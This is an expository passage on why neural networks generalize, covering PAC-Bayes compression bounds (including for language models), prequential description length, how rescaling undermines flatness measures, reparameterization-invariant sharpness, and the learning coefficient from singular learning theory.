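In the early 2000s, John Langford and Rich Caruana tested how much noise each weight of a small network could tolerate and bounded the error of the noisy network. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network in 2017. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their approach. Dziugaite and Roy used SGD to train a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which they grouped into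 two classes. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted a noise distribution to make the bound as low as possible, which favors a large volume of low-loss weights. They obtained an error bound of 16.1 percent, where guessing would be wrong about half the time. The bound applies to the network with noise in its weights, not to the one that SGD produced.

Zhou and colleagues instead reduced the number of bits by deleting weights and rounding the rest, and they added noise to the weights that remained. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their compressed network took 358 kilobytes. They could guarantee an error of at most 96.5 percent for this network, but not for the uncompressed one. Guessing has an error of 99.9 percent, so the bound is barely informative, but it was non-vacuous for a realistic problem.

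Lotfi and colleagues found a much shorter code. They write the weights as

$$w = w_0 + Av$$

where $A$ is a fixed random matrix and $v$ is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only $v$. The receiver can generate $w_0$ and $A$ from an agreed random seed, so they take almost no bits. The sender rounds each entry of $v$ to one of a few levels, which training also adjusts, and uses fewer bits for the more common levels. A network for MNIST then took 0.38 kilobytes, or about one bit for every 19 training examples. By the square-root formula, the bits alone would add 13 percentage points to the training error. With a tighter version of the theorem, they obtained a total bound of 11.6 percent.

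They repeated this on other image sets and with other priors. All the figures in the table are upper limits on the error rate, in percent. "From scratch" means the prior uses no data, "transfer" means it is centered on a network trained on a different set of images, and "own data" means it is centered on a network trained on part of the same training set.

| | Guessing | From scratch | Transfer | Own data |
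|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 99 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

These bounds apply to a single compressed network that runs without noise, but a developer would normally use the uncompressed one. To bound the uncompressed network's error, Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler surrogate that has a good bound of its own and count how often the two networks give different answers on inputs that neither has seen. If the surrogate errs on at most 12 percent of inputs and their answers differ on at most 5 percent, the original errs on at most 17 percent. The comparison needs extra inputs but no correct answers for them. The bound does not depend on the complexity of the original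 network, so that network could sit at a very sharp minimum.

### Bounds for language models

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended the compression method to language models in 2024, bounding the loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds that depend on how many internal features a model uses rather than on the description length of its weights. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and a loss of 15.62 from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. Both bounds are non-vacuous but far above the measured losses. The GPT-2 bound also relies on 200,000 calibration samples, and with 32,000 it rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

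The same approach can bound the test error of a prompt chosen while the weights stay fixed. Describing a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits under a uniform prior. This is far fewer than a network needs, but with only 100 examples the square-root term is still above 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses priors that favor plausible prompts.

The tightest of the recent bounds concern further training of a finished model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards means that the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. They proceed in three steps:

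1. They train a "teacher" version of the model with an ordinary set of adjustable extra weights.
2. They train a "student" to imitate the teacher. The student may change the original model only through a very small number of trainable values.
3. They round these values to five levels, which takes 2.3 bits per value.

A language model picks its tokens at random, so its score on a problem can vary between attempts. Zhu and colleagues handle this by treating the random numbers as part of the input. The input then determines the answer, so the usual argument applies.

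They tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using 439,000 to 2.5 million training problems for each. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percent below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 percent above that of the original model. In mathematics, describing the update added a penalty of 7 to 8 percent, which corresponds to fewer than 10,000 bits under the square-root formula. An ordinary set of extra weights gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

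The guarantee covers the rounded student but not the more accurate teacher, and it applies only to new problems from the same source as the training problems. The four billion original weights add no bits because they belong to the prior, so the bound explains why the update generalizes but not why the original model does. The guarantee strictly holds only if Qwen's developers did not train the original model on these mathematics problems, which is hard to confirm because the problems come from a public collection.

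### Why these bounds do not single out flatness

A low bound shows that the network has a short description, but not that flatness made it short. Flatness doesn't directly enter the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. Their posterior puts all its probability on one network, so there is no noise to raise the loss. Flatness may help indirectly, since rounding the weights raises the loss less in a flat minimum, but the largest saving in description length comes from training in a small random subspace.

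Their experiments with damaged data suggest that the compressibility comes largely from regularities in the data. With shuffled labels on CIFAR-10, the bound on test error was 100 percent for every size of subspace. Small subspaces could not fit the labels, and a network from a larger one took more bits to describe than the labels themselves. This supports the link between short descriptions and generalization. But SGD and training on the full dataset at every step gave nearly the same bounds: 74.7 and 75.3 percent for one network on CIFAR-10, and 11.6 and 11.2 percent on MNIST. If SGD noise favors flat minima, that preference had little effect on the bounds. The effect may be larger when training can move through the whole weight space.

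Much of the learning can also go into the prior, where the KL divergence does not measure it. For the "own data" column, Lotfi and colleagues train a network on one part of the training set, center the prior on that network and compute the bound on the rest. They found that the posterior then hardly moves from the prior, so the KL divergence is close to zero and the bound is essentially Hoeffding's inequality for a network tested on held-out examples. That inequality holds equally for flat and sharp networks, so the drop from 58.2 to 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 does not explain why the network generalizes.

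When researchers use noise, as Dziugaite and Roy did, they choose the posterior to make the bound small. The result shows that a wide region of low loss exists near the SGD solution. To show that the region's width caused the low test error, one would have to change the width while keeping everything else the same.

Finally, the bounds only limit test loss from above, so a network with a lower bound doesn't necessarily have a lower test loss. In the worked example, the bound is 0.255 for the sharp network and 0.195 for the flat one, but both could have a true test loss of 0.03, or the sharp one could be better. This kind of mismatch also occurs in practice. Lotfi and colleagues note that their bounds favor networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalize better.

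### Codes that learn as they go

Unlike the codes so far, a *prequential* code never describes the weights. The sender and receiver agree on a training procedure, including the random seed. The sender transmits the first few labels without using a network. Both then train the same network on these labels, use its predictions to code the next block, retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until none are left. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the final network.

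A coin example shows how this accounts for the bits needed to describe a model. Grünwald and Roos give a rule that predicts heads with probability $(k+\tfrac12)/(m+1)$ after $k$ heads in $m$ tosses. If the first four tosses are all heads, the predictions are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8, and the four results take 1.87 bits instead of 4. Someone who knew in advance that the coin always lands heads would need no bits. The difference of 1.87 bits is the *regret*, the extra bits needed because the coin's behavior has to be learned along the way.

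In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier compared this method with the variational code, the modern form of Hinton and van Camp's scheme with independent noise on each weight. The table shows the best result for each code, in thousands of bits, including the bits used to encode the model. The figure for 32-bit weights counts only the bits for the weights.

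| | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without a network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Every weight at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(The paper's text gives slightly worse figures for the variational code than the table does, with 24.1 thousand bits on MNIST and accuracies of 95.5 percent on MNIST and 61.6 percent on CIFAR-10.) Both methods compress the labels, but the prequential code is a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10. The rows describe different networks because the variational code did best with small networks, which classify less accurately.

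This matters for flatness because the variational code is the one that uses fewer bits when the weights tolerate more noise. Blier and Ollivier suggest that its training may have failed to find the best noise levels, or that independent noise may approximate the true posterior badly, as MacKay had warned Hinton and van Camp. They doubt that the prior is the cause, since several priors gave similar results. Even the exact Bayesian posterior might give a longer code than the prequential method. In classical statistical models, the codes agree to within a constant, at about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits per weight, but neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind that result. In any case, measuring flatness with independent noise misses much of what makes these networks compressible.

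However, the short prequential code is weak evidence about *why* networks generalize. Each block contains labels the network has not yet seen, so the code length is a sum of test losses as the training set grows. A network that generalizes well from little data therefore gets a short code by definition.

### Regret as a measure of the weights

By the end of a prequential message, the receiver knows the weights, so some of the bits must in effect have described them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates how many from the curve of the loss on each new label, which falls as the network learns. The area between the curve and its final level is the model's description length. Yang and colleagues use the regret, the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on all the training labels, in bits. They prove that, on average, the regret is at least a certain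 description length of the weights.

That description length, unlike the one from flat minimum search, uses as its prior the distribution of weights that the training recipe would produce if the inputs stayed the same and new labels were drawn from their true distribution. Nobody can write down this code, because nobody knows the true distribution. If every input has only one possible label and training has no randomness, the recipe can produce only one set of weights, and describing them takes zero bits regardless of the curvature of the loss.

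The proof also requires that no observer who knew the inputs, the training recipe and the final weights could give the training labels more probability than the final network does. Yang and colleagues cannot check this condition directly in real networks, but they note that it fails when the network underfits or when it memorizes so strongly that the weights almost reveal the labels. The theorem may therefore not cover lookup solutions, which are the case of most interest here.

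They also derive bounds on test error, but these can never be informative. The argument pools the training and test examples and splits them at random. It rules out a test result only if its probability under a random split is below some threshold. Because their code must specify the split as well as the weights, the threshold is below one divided by the number of possible splits. The probability of getting every test example wrong is always above this threshold, so the bound always allows a test error of 100 percent. Their bound for randomized training has the same problem.

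The experimental results are stronger. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size, weight decay, random seed and the sample of images. Among those with a training accuracy above 85 percent, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with both the gap between test and training loss and the gap in error rates. A direct estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with these gaps. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, the correlations for regret also exceeded 0.9. Three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, so their regret cannot be a description length.

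One would expect a high correlation from the way Yang and colleagues compute regret. The last of their 40 blocks contains about an eighth of the training set, and its code length is the loss of a nearly finished network on examples it has not seen. Subtracting the final training loss gives roughly the gap that regret is supposed to predict. The result makes regret a practical way to estimate generalization without a separate test set. But they did not measure curvature, so the result does not show whether the networks with low regret were also the flat ones.

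## Rescaling a network can make the same function look sharp

The curvature of the loss depends on how a network's weights are scaled as well as on the function they compute. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Laurent Dinh and colleagues used this to argue that most measures of flatness cannot explain why a network generalizes.

Their main argument concerns ReLU networks, in which a hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input to such a unit becomes ten times as large, so does its output. We can therefore multiply all the weights of one layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide the next layer's weights by $\alpha$ without changing the network's outputs. This rescaling is a *reparameterization*, a change of weights that keeps the network's function the same.

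### Two weights and one function

The smallest case has one hidden unit, with a weight $w_1$ leading into it and a weight $w_2$ leading out. The only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. As long as $w_1$ is positive, the network's output for this input is $w_1w_2$, and half the squared error is

$$L(w_1,w_2) = \tfrac12\,(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

The loss is zero wherever $w_1w_2=1$, for instance at $(1, 1)$ and at $(10, 0.1)$. These two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error. At any such point the Hessian is

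$$\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1\\ 1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and zero, so the trace equals the top eigenvalue. Both are 2 at $(1,1)$, 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$, and about a million at $(1000, 0.001)$.

### What rescaling does to each measure

The same thing happens in larger networks. Rescaling by $\alpha$ divides the curvatures within the enlarged layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those within the shrunken layer by $\alpha^2$. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of a ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled, without changing the function, to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and hence its trace, arbitrarily large. A network that generalizes well can therefore be made sharper than any given competitor and still generalize equally well.

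Counting the steep directions doesn't avoid this problem, because rescaling can produce many large eigenvalues, not just one. In a network with $K$ layers of weights, one can divide every layer except the smallest by $\beta$ and multiply the smallest by $\beta^{K-1}$. The curvatures in all the other layers then grow by a factor of $\beta^2$. If $r$ eigenvalues were nonzero to begin with and the smallest layer has $m$ weights, at least $r-m$ eigenvalues can become arbitrarily large at once. With 500 nonzero eigenvalues and a smallest layer of ten weights, that is at least 490.

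Another common measure is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. With a distance of 0.1, the loss near $(1,1)$ reaches only 0.011. Near $(10, 0.1)$ it reaches 0.5, because $w_2$ can fall to zero or double. In general, one can shrink a layer until the allowed distance is enough to set all its weights to zero. The neighborhood then contains a network that ignores its input, so the highest loss is at least as high as that network's. Some researchers search only within a random subspace of the weights, and Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with that version in ordinary ReLU networks.

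Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, the size of the connected region of low loss, fails differently, because it makes every minimum equally flat. In the two-weight network, the loss stays below 0.005 as long as $w_1w_2$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. At a given $w_1$, this leaves a strip of width $0.2/w_1$ for $w_2$. The strip gets thinner as $w_1$ grows, but its total area is still infinite, because each tenfold increase in $w_1$ adds an area of 0.46. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless a whole layer is zero. Limiting the range of the weights makes the volume finite, and the learning coefficient then describes how fast the volume shrinks as the loss tolerance is reduced.

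Curvature also depends on how the weights are written. Suppose a network stores a number $\eta$ and uses $w=\eta^3$ as its weight. At a minimum, the curvature with respect to $\eta$ is $9\eta^4$ times the curvature with respect to $w$. If two minima at $w=1$ and $w=0.001$ have the same curvature with respect to $w$, their curvatures with respect to $\eta$ differ by a factor of 10,000.

Some standard methods change the coordinates in this way. *Weight normalization* writes a layer's weights as $s\,v/\|v\|$, a size $s$ times a direction, so the length of $v$ has no effect on the function. Making $v$ ten times longer divides the curvature with respect to $v$ by 100. Changing the length of $v$ therefore gives every minimum equivalents that are as sharp or as flat as one likes. By contrast, rescaling the two-weight network cannot bring its top eigenvalue below 2.

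### The effect on the bit count

In the two-weight network, rescaling doesn't change the number of bits if the sender can choose a separate precision for each weight. With the earlier tolerance of 0.005, each weight at $(1,1)$ can shift by 0.1 on its own. At $(10, 0.1)$ the allowed shifts are 1 and 0.01, so the box of acceptable weights has the same area. If both weights can range from −30 to 30, the pair takes 16.5 bits at both points. The penalty in flat minimum search doesn't change either, since here it is $\log_2|w_1|+\log_2|w_2|$, which is zero at both points.

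A Gaussian prior centered on zero gives a different answer. If the prior's standard deviation is 1 and the noise in each weight equals that weight's tolerance, the KL divergence is 6.7 bits at $(1,1)$ and 78.1 bits at $(10,0.1)$. Nearly all of the difference arises because 10 is far from the prior's center. If the prior's standard deviation is 10, the figures are 11.9 and 12.6 bits. Curvature affects the result only if the sender must use the same noise level for both weights. To keep the same average loss, the noise must then be about seven times smaller at $(10,0.1)$ than at $(1,1)$, which adds 5.6 bits for the two weights together.

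The area stayed the same because each layer has one weight. When layers with $n_1$ and $n_2$ weights are multiplied and divided by $\alpha$, the volume of a small region changes by a factor of

$$\alpha^{\,n_1-n_2}$$

A ReLU network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 50 weights in its first layer and 5 in its second. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves the function unchanged, but it doubles 50 tolerances and halves 5, so the volume grows by a factor of $2^{45}$. Under a uniform prior, the same function now takes 45 fewer bits to describe. The penalty in flat minimum search would also fall by 45 bits, so the method could keep lowering it by scaling up the larger layer until the weights reach the edge of their range.

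Rescaling a network doesn't lengthen the shortest description of its function. The receiver only needs a network with the right outputs, so the sender can rescale $(10,0.1)$ to $(1,1)$ before sending it. The number of bits needed at any one setting is an upper limit on the length of that shortest description, and the equivalent setting that needs the fewest bits gives the lowest such limit.

Dinh and colleagues attribute the problem to replacing KL divergence with flatness. A change of coordinates leaves the KL divergence the same if it is applied to both the prior and the posterior. Curvature leaves out the prior, which would otherwise offset the effect of the change.

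### Measures that survive rescaling

In *Normalized Flat Minima*, Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues put the prior back. They start from the PAC-Bayes bound and let each layer have its own prior width, which they choose after training from a list fixed in advance. They set this width equal to the noise $\sigma_l$ in layer $l$, so that the precision part of the KL divergence vanishes and only the distance part remains. The layer then contributes

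$$H_l\,\sigma_l^2 + \frac{\|W_l\|^2}{2\lambda\sigma_l^2}$$

to the bound. Here $\|W_l\|^2$ is the sum of the layer's squared weights, $H_l$ is the sum of the curvatures along its individual weights, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how heavily the bound counts description length. At the best noise level for each layer, the total is proportional to

$$\sum_l \sqrt{\|W_l\|^2\,H_l}$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues call this matrix-normalized sharpness. It equals 2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$. (The KL divergence would actually be smallest with a prior somewhat wider than the noise, but it would still depend only on the ratio of $\|W_l\|$ to $\sigma_l$, so rescaling a layer would have no effect.)

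One can also rescale a single hidden unit, by multiplying its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones, and this does change matrix-normalized sharpness. Take two hidden units with all four weights equal to 1 and a correct output of 2. Rescaling one unit by 10 raises the measure from 4 to 20.2. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore give the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a layer a noise level of $\sigma_i\sigma'_j$ and define *normalized sharpness* as the sum over layers of

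$$\min_{\sigma,\sigma'}\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial W_{ij}^2}(\sigma_i\sigma'_j)^2+\frac{W_{ij}^2}{2\lambda(\sigma_i\sigma'_j)^2}\right)$$

With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, as in the paper, this is 8 before and after rescaling the unit. Giving every weight its own prior width would also work, but for a layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the sender would have to specify a million widths instead of 2,000.

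The scale of the weights can matter even when nobody rescales a network on purpose. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. The gap between training and test accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the trace and 0.91 with normalized sharpness. But they used a different loss function for each measure, so the normalization may not explain all of the improvement.

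*Adaptive sharpness* changes the neighborhood instead of the curvature. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define it as

$$\max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)-L(w), \qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|)$$

Each weight can thus move in proportion to its own size. In the two-weight network with $\rho=0.1$, the measure is 0.011 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$. It doesn't change when whole layers or single units are rescaled. Dividing by the size of a whole layer would not cancel the rescaling of a single unit. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each $|w_i|$ for numerical stability, which makes the invariance approximate. A network also adds constants, called biases, to the inputs of its units. To make the measure independent of shifts in the biases, one has to replace their sizes in $T_w$ by constants, but the measure then depends on their scale.

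Adaptive sharpness also does not account for a symmetry of transformers. Attention compares tokens through the product of two weight matrices with no ReLU in between, so one can multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and undo this in the other. This can mix hidden units as well as scale them. In a small example, two pairs of weights, $u$ and $v$, replace $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(u\cdot v-1)^2$. Rotating both pairs from $(1,0)$ to $(0.71,0.71)$ changes neither the function nor the top eigenvalue, which stays at 2. But adaptive sharpness at $\rho=0.1$ falls from 0.011 to 0.005. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, address this by treating all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measuring distances between such points. Adaptive sharpness is a first-order approximation to their measure.

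Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, look at one layer at a time. They use the fact that distorting the layer's input features by a matrix $A$ has the same effect as changing its weights from $W$ to $W+WA$. Robustness to changes in the features therefore depends on how the loss responds to weight changes in proportion to $W$. Their measure, *relative flatness*, is

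$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle W_s, W_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

where $W_s$ holds the weights into unit $s$, and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights into $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper minimum. In linear regression with squared error, it reduces to the usual penalty on squared weights. The link to generalization requires that small changes in the features leave the correct label unchanged.

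Relative flatness survives rescaling of whole layers, and of single units except those that feed the chosen layer. In the example with two hidden units, rescaling one of them by 10 leaves the value for the first layer at 4 but raises the value for the second from 4 to 102. Petzka and colleagues remove this exception by first dividing each feature by its spread over the training examples. (They call this the variance, but the invariance requires the standard deviation.)

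### Invariance to any change of coordinates

All of these measures can still change if one writes the weights in new coordinates, as with the cube. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, measure a change of weights by how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities. For a small change $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ in natural-logarithm units, where $F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*. With $g_i$ as the gradient of the loss on example $i$, their *information-geometric sharpness* is

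$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^\top F^{\dagger} g_i$$

Here $F^\dagger$ is an inverse of $F$ that ignores directions in which the predictions don't change. Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters $g_i$ and $F$ in ways that cancel, so it leaves the measure unchanged, as do all the rescalings above.

This invariance can remove information about generalization. If a network has so many weights that a small change to them can adjust its prediction on each training example separately, the formula simplifies to the sum of $(1-p_i)/p_i$ over the training examples, where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for example $i$. Two such networks with the same training probabilities get the same value, even if one generalizes and the other has memorized. The measure also takes a lot of compute, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025)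 leaves it out because computing it was not feasible for its networks and datasets.

| | Rescaling a layer | Rescaling one unit | Any new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue or trace | changes | changes | changes |
| Matrix-normalized sharpness | same | changes | changes |
| Normalized sharpness | same | same | changes |
| Adaptive sharpness | same | same | changes |
| Relative flatness | same | same, after standardizing features | changes |
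| Information-geometric sharpness | same | same | same |

Invariance to new coordinates is also easier to get than the table suggests. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) points out that any way of measuring distance gives an invariant flatness if one converts it along with the weights. Invariance is therefore no reason to prefer the Fisher matrix. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defends the Fisher matrix as the canonical choice because, by a theorem of Čencov, it gives the only way of measuring distance that stays the same when one summarizes the data without losing relevant information. But the theorem concerns how one encodes the data and does not show that the resulting flatness predicts test error.

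### A proxy that depends on more than the function

An invariant measure can lose its invariance when researchers replace it with something cheaper to compute. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines an upper bound on relative flatness for the last layer of a classifier. Let $h$ be the layer's input, $W$ its weights with one row per class, and $p$ the list of predicted probabilities. The bound for one example is

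$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,(1-\|p\|^2)$$

The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between the classes' scores, so adding the same numbers to every row of $W$ doesn't change them. Exact relative flatness doesn't change either, but the bound can grow without limit. With one feature and two classes, rows of 1 and −1 give the same predictions as rows of 10 and 8, but the bound is 82 times as large for the second pair. Even the common convention of setting one class's row to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with rows that average to zero.

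The error is small when weights are stored in the usual way. In five image classifiers, the bound began 10 to 12 percent above its value for centered rows, and weight decay brought it closer during training. The problem is more serious when the bound is used as a training penalty, as it was in an experiment on grokking. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks that computed the same function, then shifted the rows of one network in each pair to make its bound 100 times as large. After one training step with the penalty, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. In the pairs trained on modular subtraction, they disagreed on 15 to 21 percent of answers. Subtracting the average row before computing the bound fixed this, although in trained modular-addition networks the corrected bound was still about 100 times the exact value.

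In another test, Opazo held the bound at about 100 times its normal value in five networks by changing only the part of the weights that has no effect on predictions. Each network grokked at exactly the same time as its unmodified counterpart.

### What the objection refutes

The networks at $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ have the same test error, so a low top eigenvalue or trace cannot by itself explain why a network generalizes. A difference in raw curvature between two networks also means little if their weights differ in scale, or if only one of them uses weight normalization.

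But training won't necessarily reach a sharp equivalent just because one exists. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps leaves $w_1^2-w_2^2$ almost unchanged, so training that starts at $(0.5,0.5)$ ends at $(1,1)$, far from $(10,0.1)$. Networks trained with the same recipe may have similar enough scales for their curvatures to be comparable, but whether curvature then predicts test error has to be tested by experiment.

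The objection also weakens high curvature as evidence more than low curvature, because rescaling can make curvature high but can lower it only so far. If the Hessian's trace is $T_1$ over one layer's weights in a ReLU network and $T_2$ over another's, rescaling one layer against the other changes the total to $T_1/\alpha^2+\alpha^2T_2$, which is never less than $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$. A low trace in a plain ReLU network therefore cannot come from rescaling alone.

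## Measuring volume instead of curvature

The earlier formula for description length, $\sum_i \tfrac12\log_2(nh_i)$, fails when any direction has zero curvature, and every ReLU network has such a direction because its weights can be rescaled without changing its output. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls this sum ill-defined for neural networks. Dropping the zero-curvature directions would not be enough, because the loss may still rise along them, only more slowly than a parabola.

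*Basin volume* is the volume of weight space around a solution in which the loss stays below a threshold. If the basin fills a fraction $v$ of the allowed range, specifying it takes $-\log_2 v$ bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes use the same idea, but a basin can have any shape.

### Three valleys

Take two weights, $x$ and $y$, that both lie between −1 and 1, so that the allowed range is a square of area 4. With the loss $x^2+y^2$, the weights that keep the loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$. With the loss $x^2$, the second weight has no effect, and the low-loss region is a strip of area $4\sqrt\epsilon$. With the loss $x^2y^2$, it is a cross whose arms run along the two axes and get thinner toward the edges. Its area is

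$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\Big)$$

At the center of the square, the curvatures are 2 and 2 for the first loss, 2 and 0 for the second, and 0 and 0 for the third. The Hessian of $x^2y^2$ is therefore the same there as that of a constant loss, although $x^2y^2$ rises to 1 at the corners. The areas give a finite number of bits in all three cases:

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | $x^2+y^2$ | $x^2$ | $x^2y^2$ |
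|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.0 bits | 3.3 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 0.0001 | 13.6 bits | 6.6 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 0.000001 | 20.3 bits | 10.0 bits | 7.0 bits |

Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance adds 6.6 bits in the first column and 3.3 in the second. In the third column, the first cut adds 2.6 bits and the next adds 2.8, and the increase slowly approaches 3.3 with further cuts.

### The learning coefficient

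The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. One of its central results is that, for a very broad class of losses, the basin volume at a small tolerance follows

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. Apart from the logarithmic factor, halving the tolerance adds $\lambda$ bits to the description. The coefficient is 1 for $x^2+y^2$ and $\tfrac12$ for the other two losses. The multiplicity is 2 for $x^2y^2$, which accounts for the logarithm in its area, and 1 for the others.

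One can find these values without calculating areas. Suppose the loss is a product of even powers, $u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots$, and a small piece of volume is proportional to $|u_1|^{h_1}|u_2|^{h_2}\cdots$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest of the ratios

$$\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}$$

and $m$ is the number of weights that share this smallest ratio. For $x^2$ the ratio is $\tfrac12$. For $x^2y^2$ it is $\tfrac12$ twice. The loss $x^2+y^2$ is not a product, but substituting $x=u$ and $y=uv$ turns it into $u^2(1+v^2)$. The second factor is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. A small piece of area is now proportional to $|u|$, so the ratio is $(1+1)/2=1$. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable substitutions always exist, but they are hard to find for a real network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists only a few types of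 network for which mathematicians have exact values or upper bounds.

If the loss curves upward in all $d$ directions, $\lambda$ equals $d/2$. In a neural network, $\lambda$ can be much lower and depends on the data. Lau and Furman's group define a local version that counts only weights in a small ball around a given solution. Their definition uses the expected loss over the data distribution, not the training loss.

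A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. This can change $c$ but not the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which is therefore $\tfrac12$ at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ in the previous section's two-weight ReLU network. The result doesn't cover the substitution $w = \eta^3$ when the minimum is at $w = 0$, because the cube root isn't smooth there. This substitution turns the loss $w^2$ into $\eta^6$ and lowers the coefficient from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac16$.

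Because of this invariance, the learning coefficient ignores steepness. The losses $x^2$ and $100x^2$ have the same learning coefficient, although the second takes 3.3 more bits to describe at any small tolerance. With millions of weights, such constant differences could add up to more bits than a difference in $\lambda$ contributes. Two minima with the same learning coefficient can therefore have very different curvatures and, at a realistic tolerance, very different description lengths.

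### A two-part code for singular models

Urdshals and colleagues build a code around this volume. The sender and receiver share the architecture of the network, and the message works as follows:

1. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, they agree on a finite list of probability distributions. Whatever its weights, the network's predictions have a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$ from some entry on the list.
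2. They measure the volume of weights whose predictions are within $\epsilon$ of each entry. An entry whose volume is a fraction $v$ of the whole weight space has a name about $-\log_2 v$ bits long.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, sends the name of the nearest entry, and then sends the data coded with that entry's probabilities.

As with a single weight, the best tolerance is proportional to $1/n$, here because the best fit to $n$ examples already differs from the true distribution by about that much. Compared with a code built for the true distribution, the excess length is then

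$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{a term that stays bounded as } n \text{ grows}$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ examples, a tolerance of $1/n$ is 0.0001, so the row for 0.0001 in the table above gives the length of the name at that tolerance. When $\lambda=d/2$, the leading term is $\tfrac12\log n$ per weight, as in the Hessian formula, and curvature affects only the bounded term.

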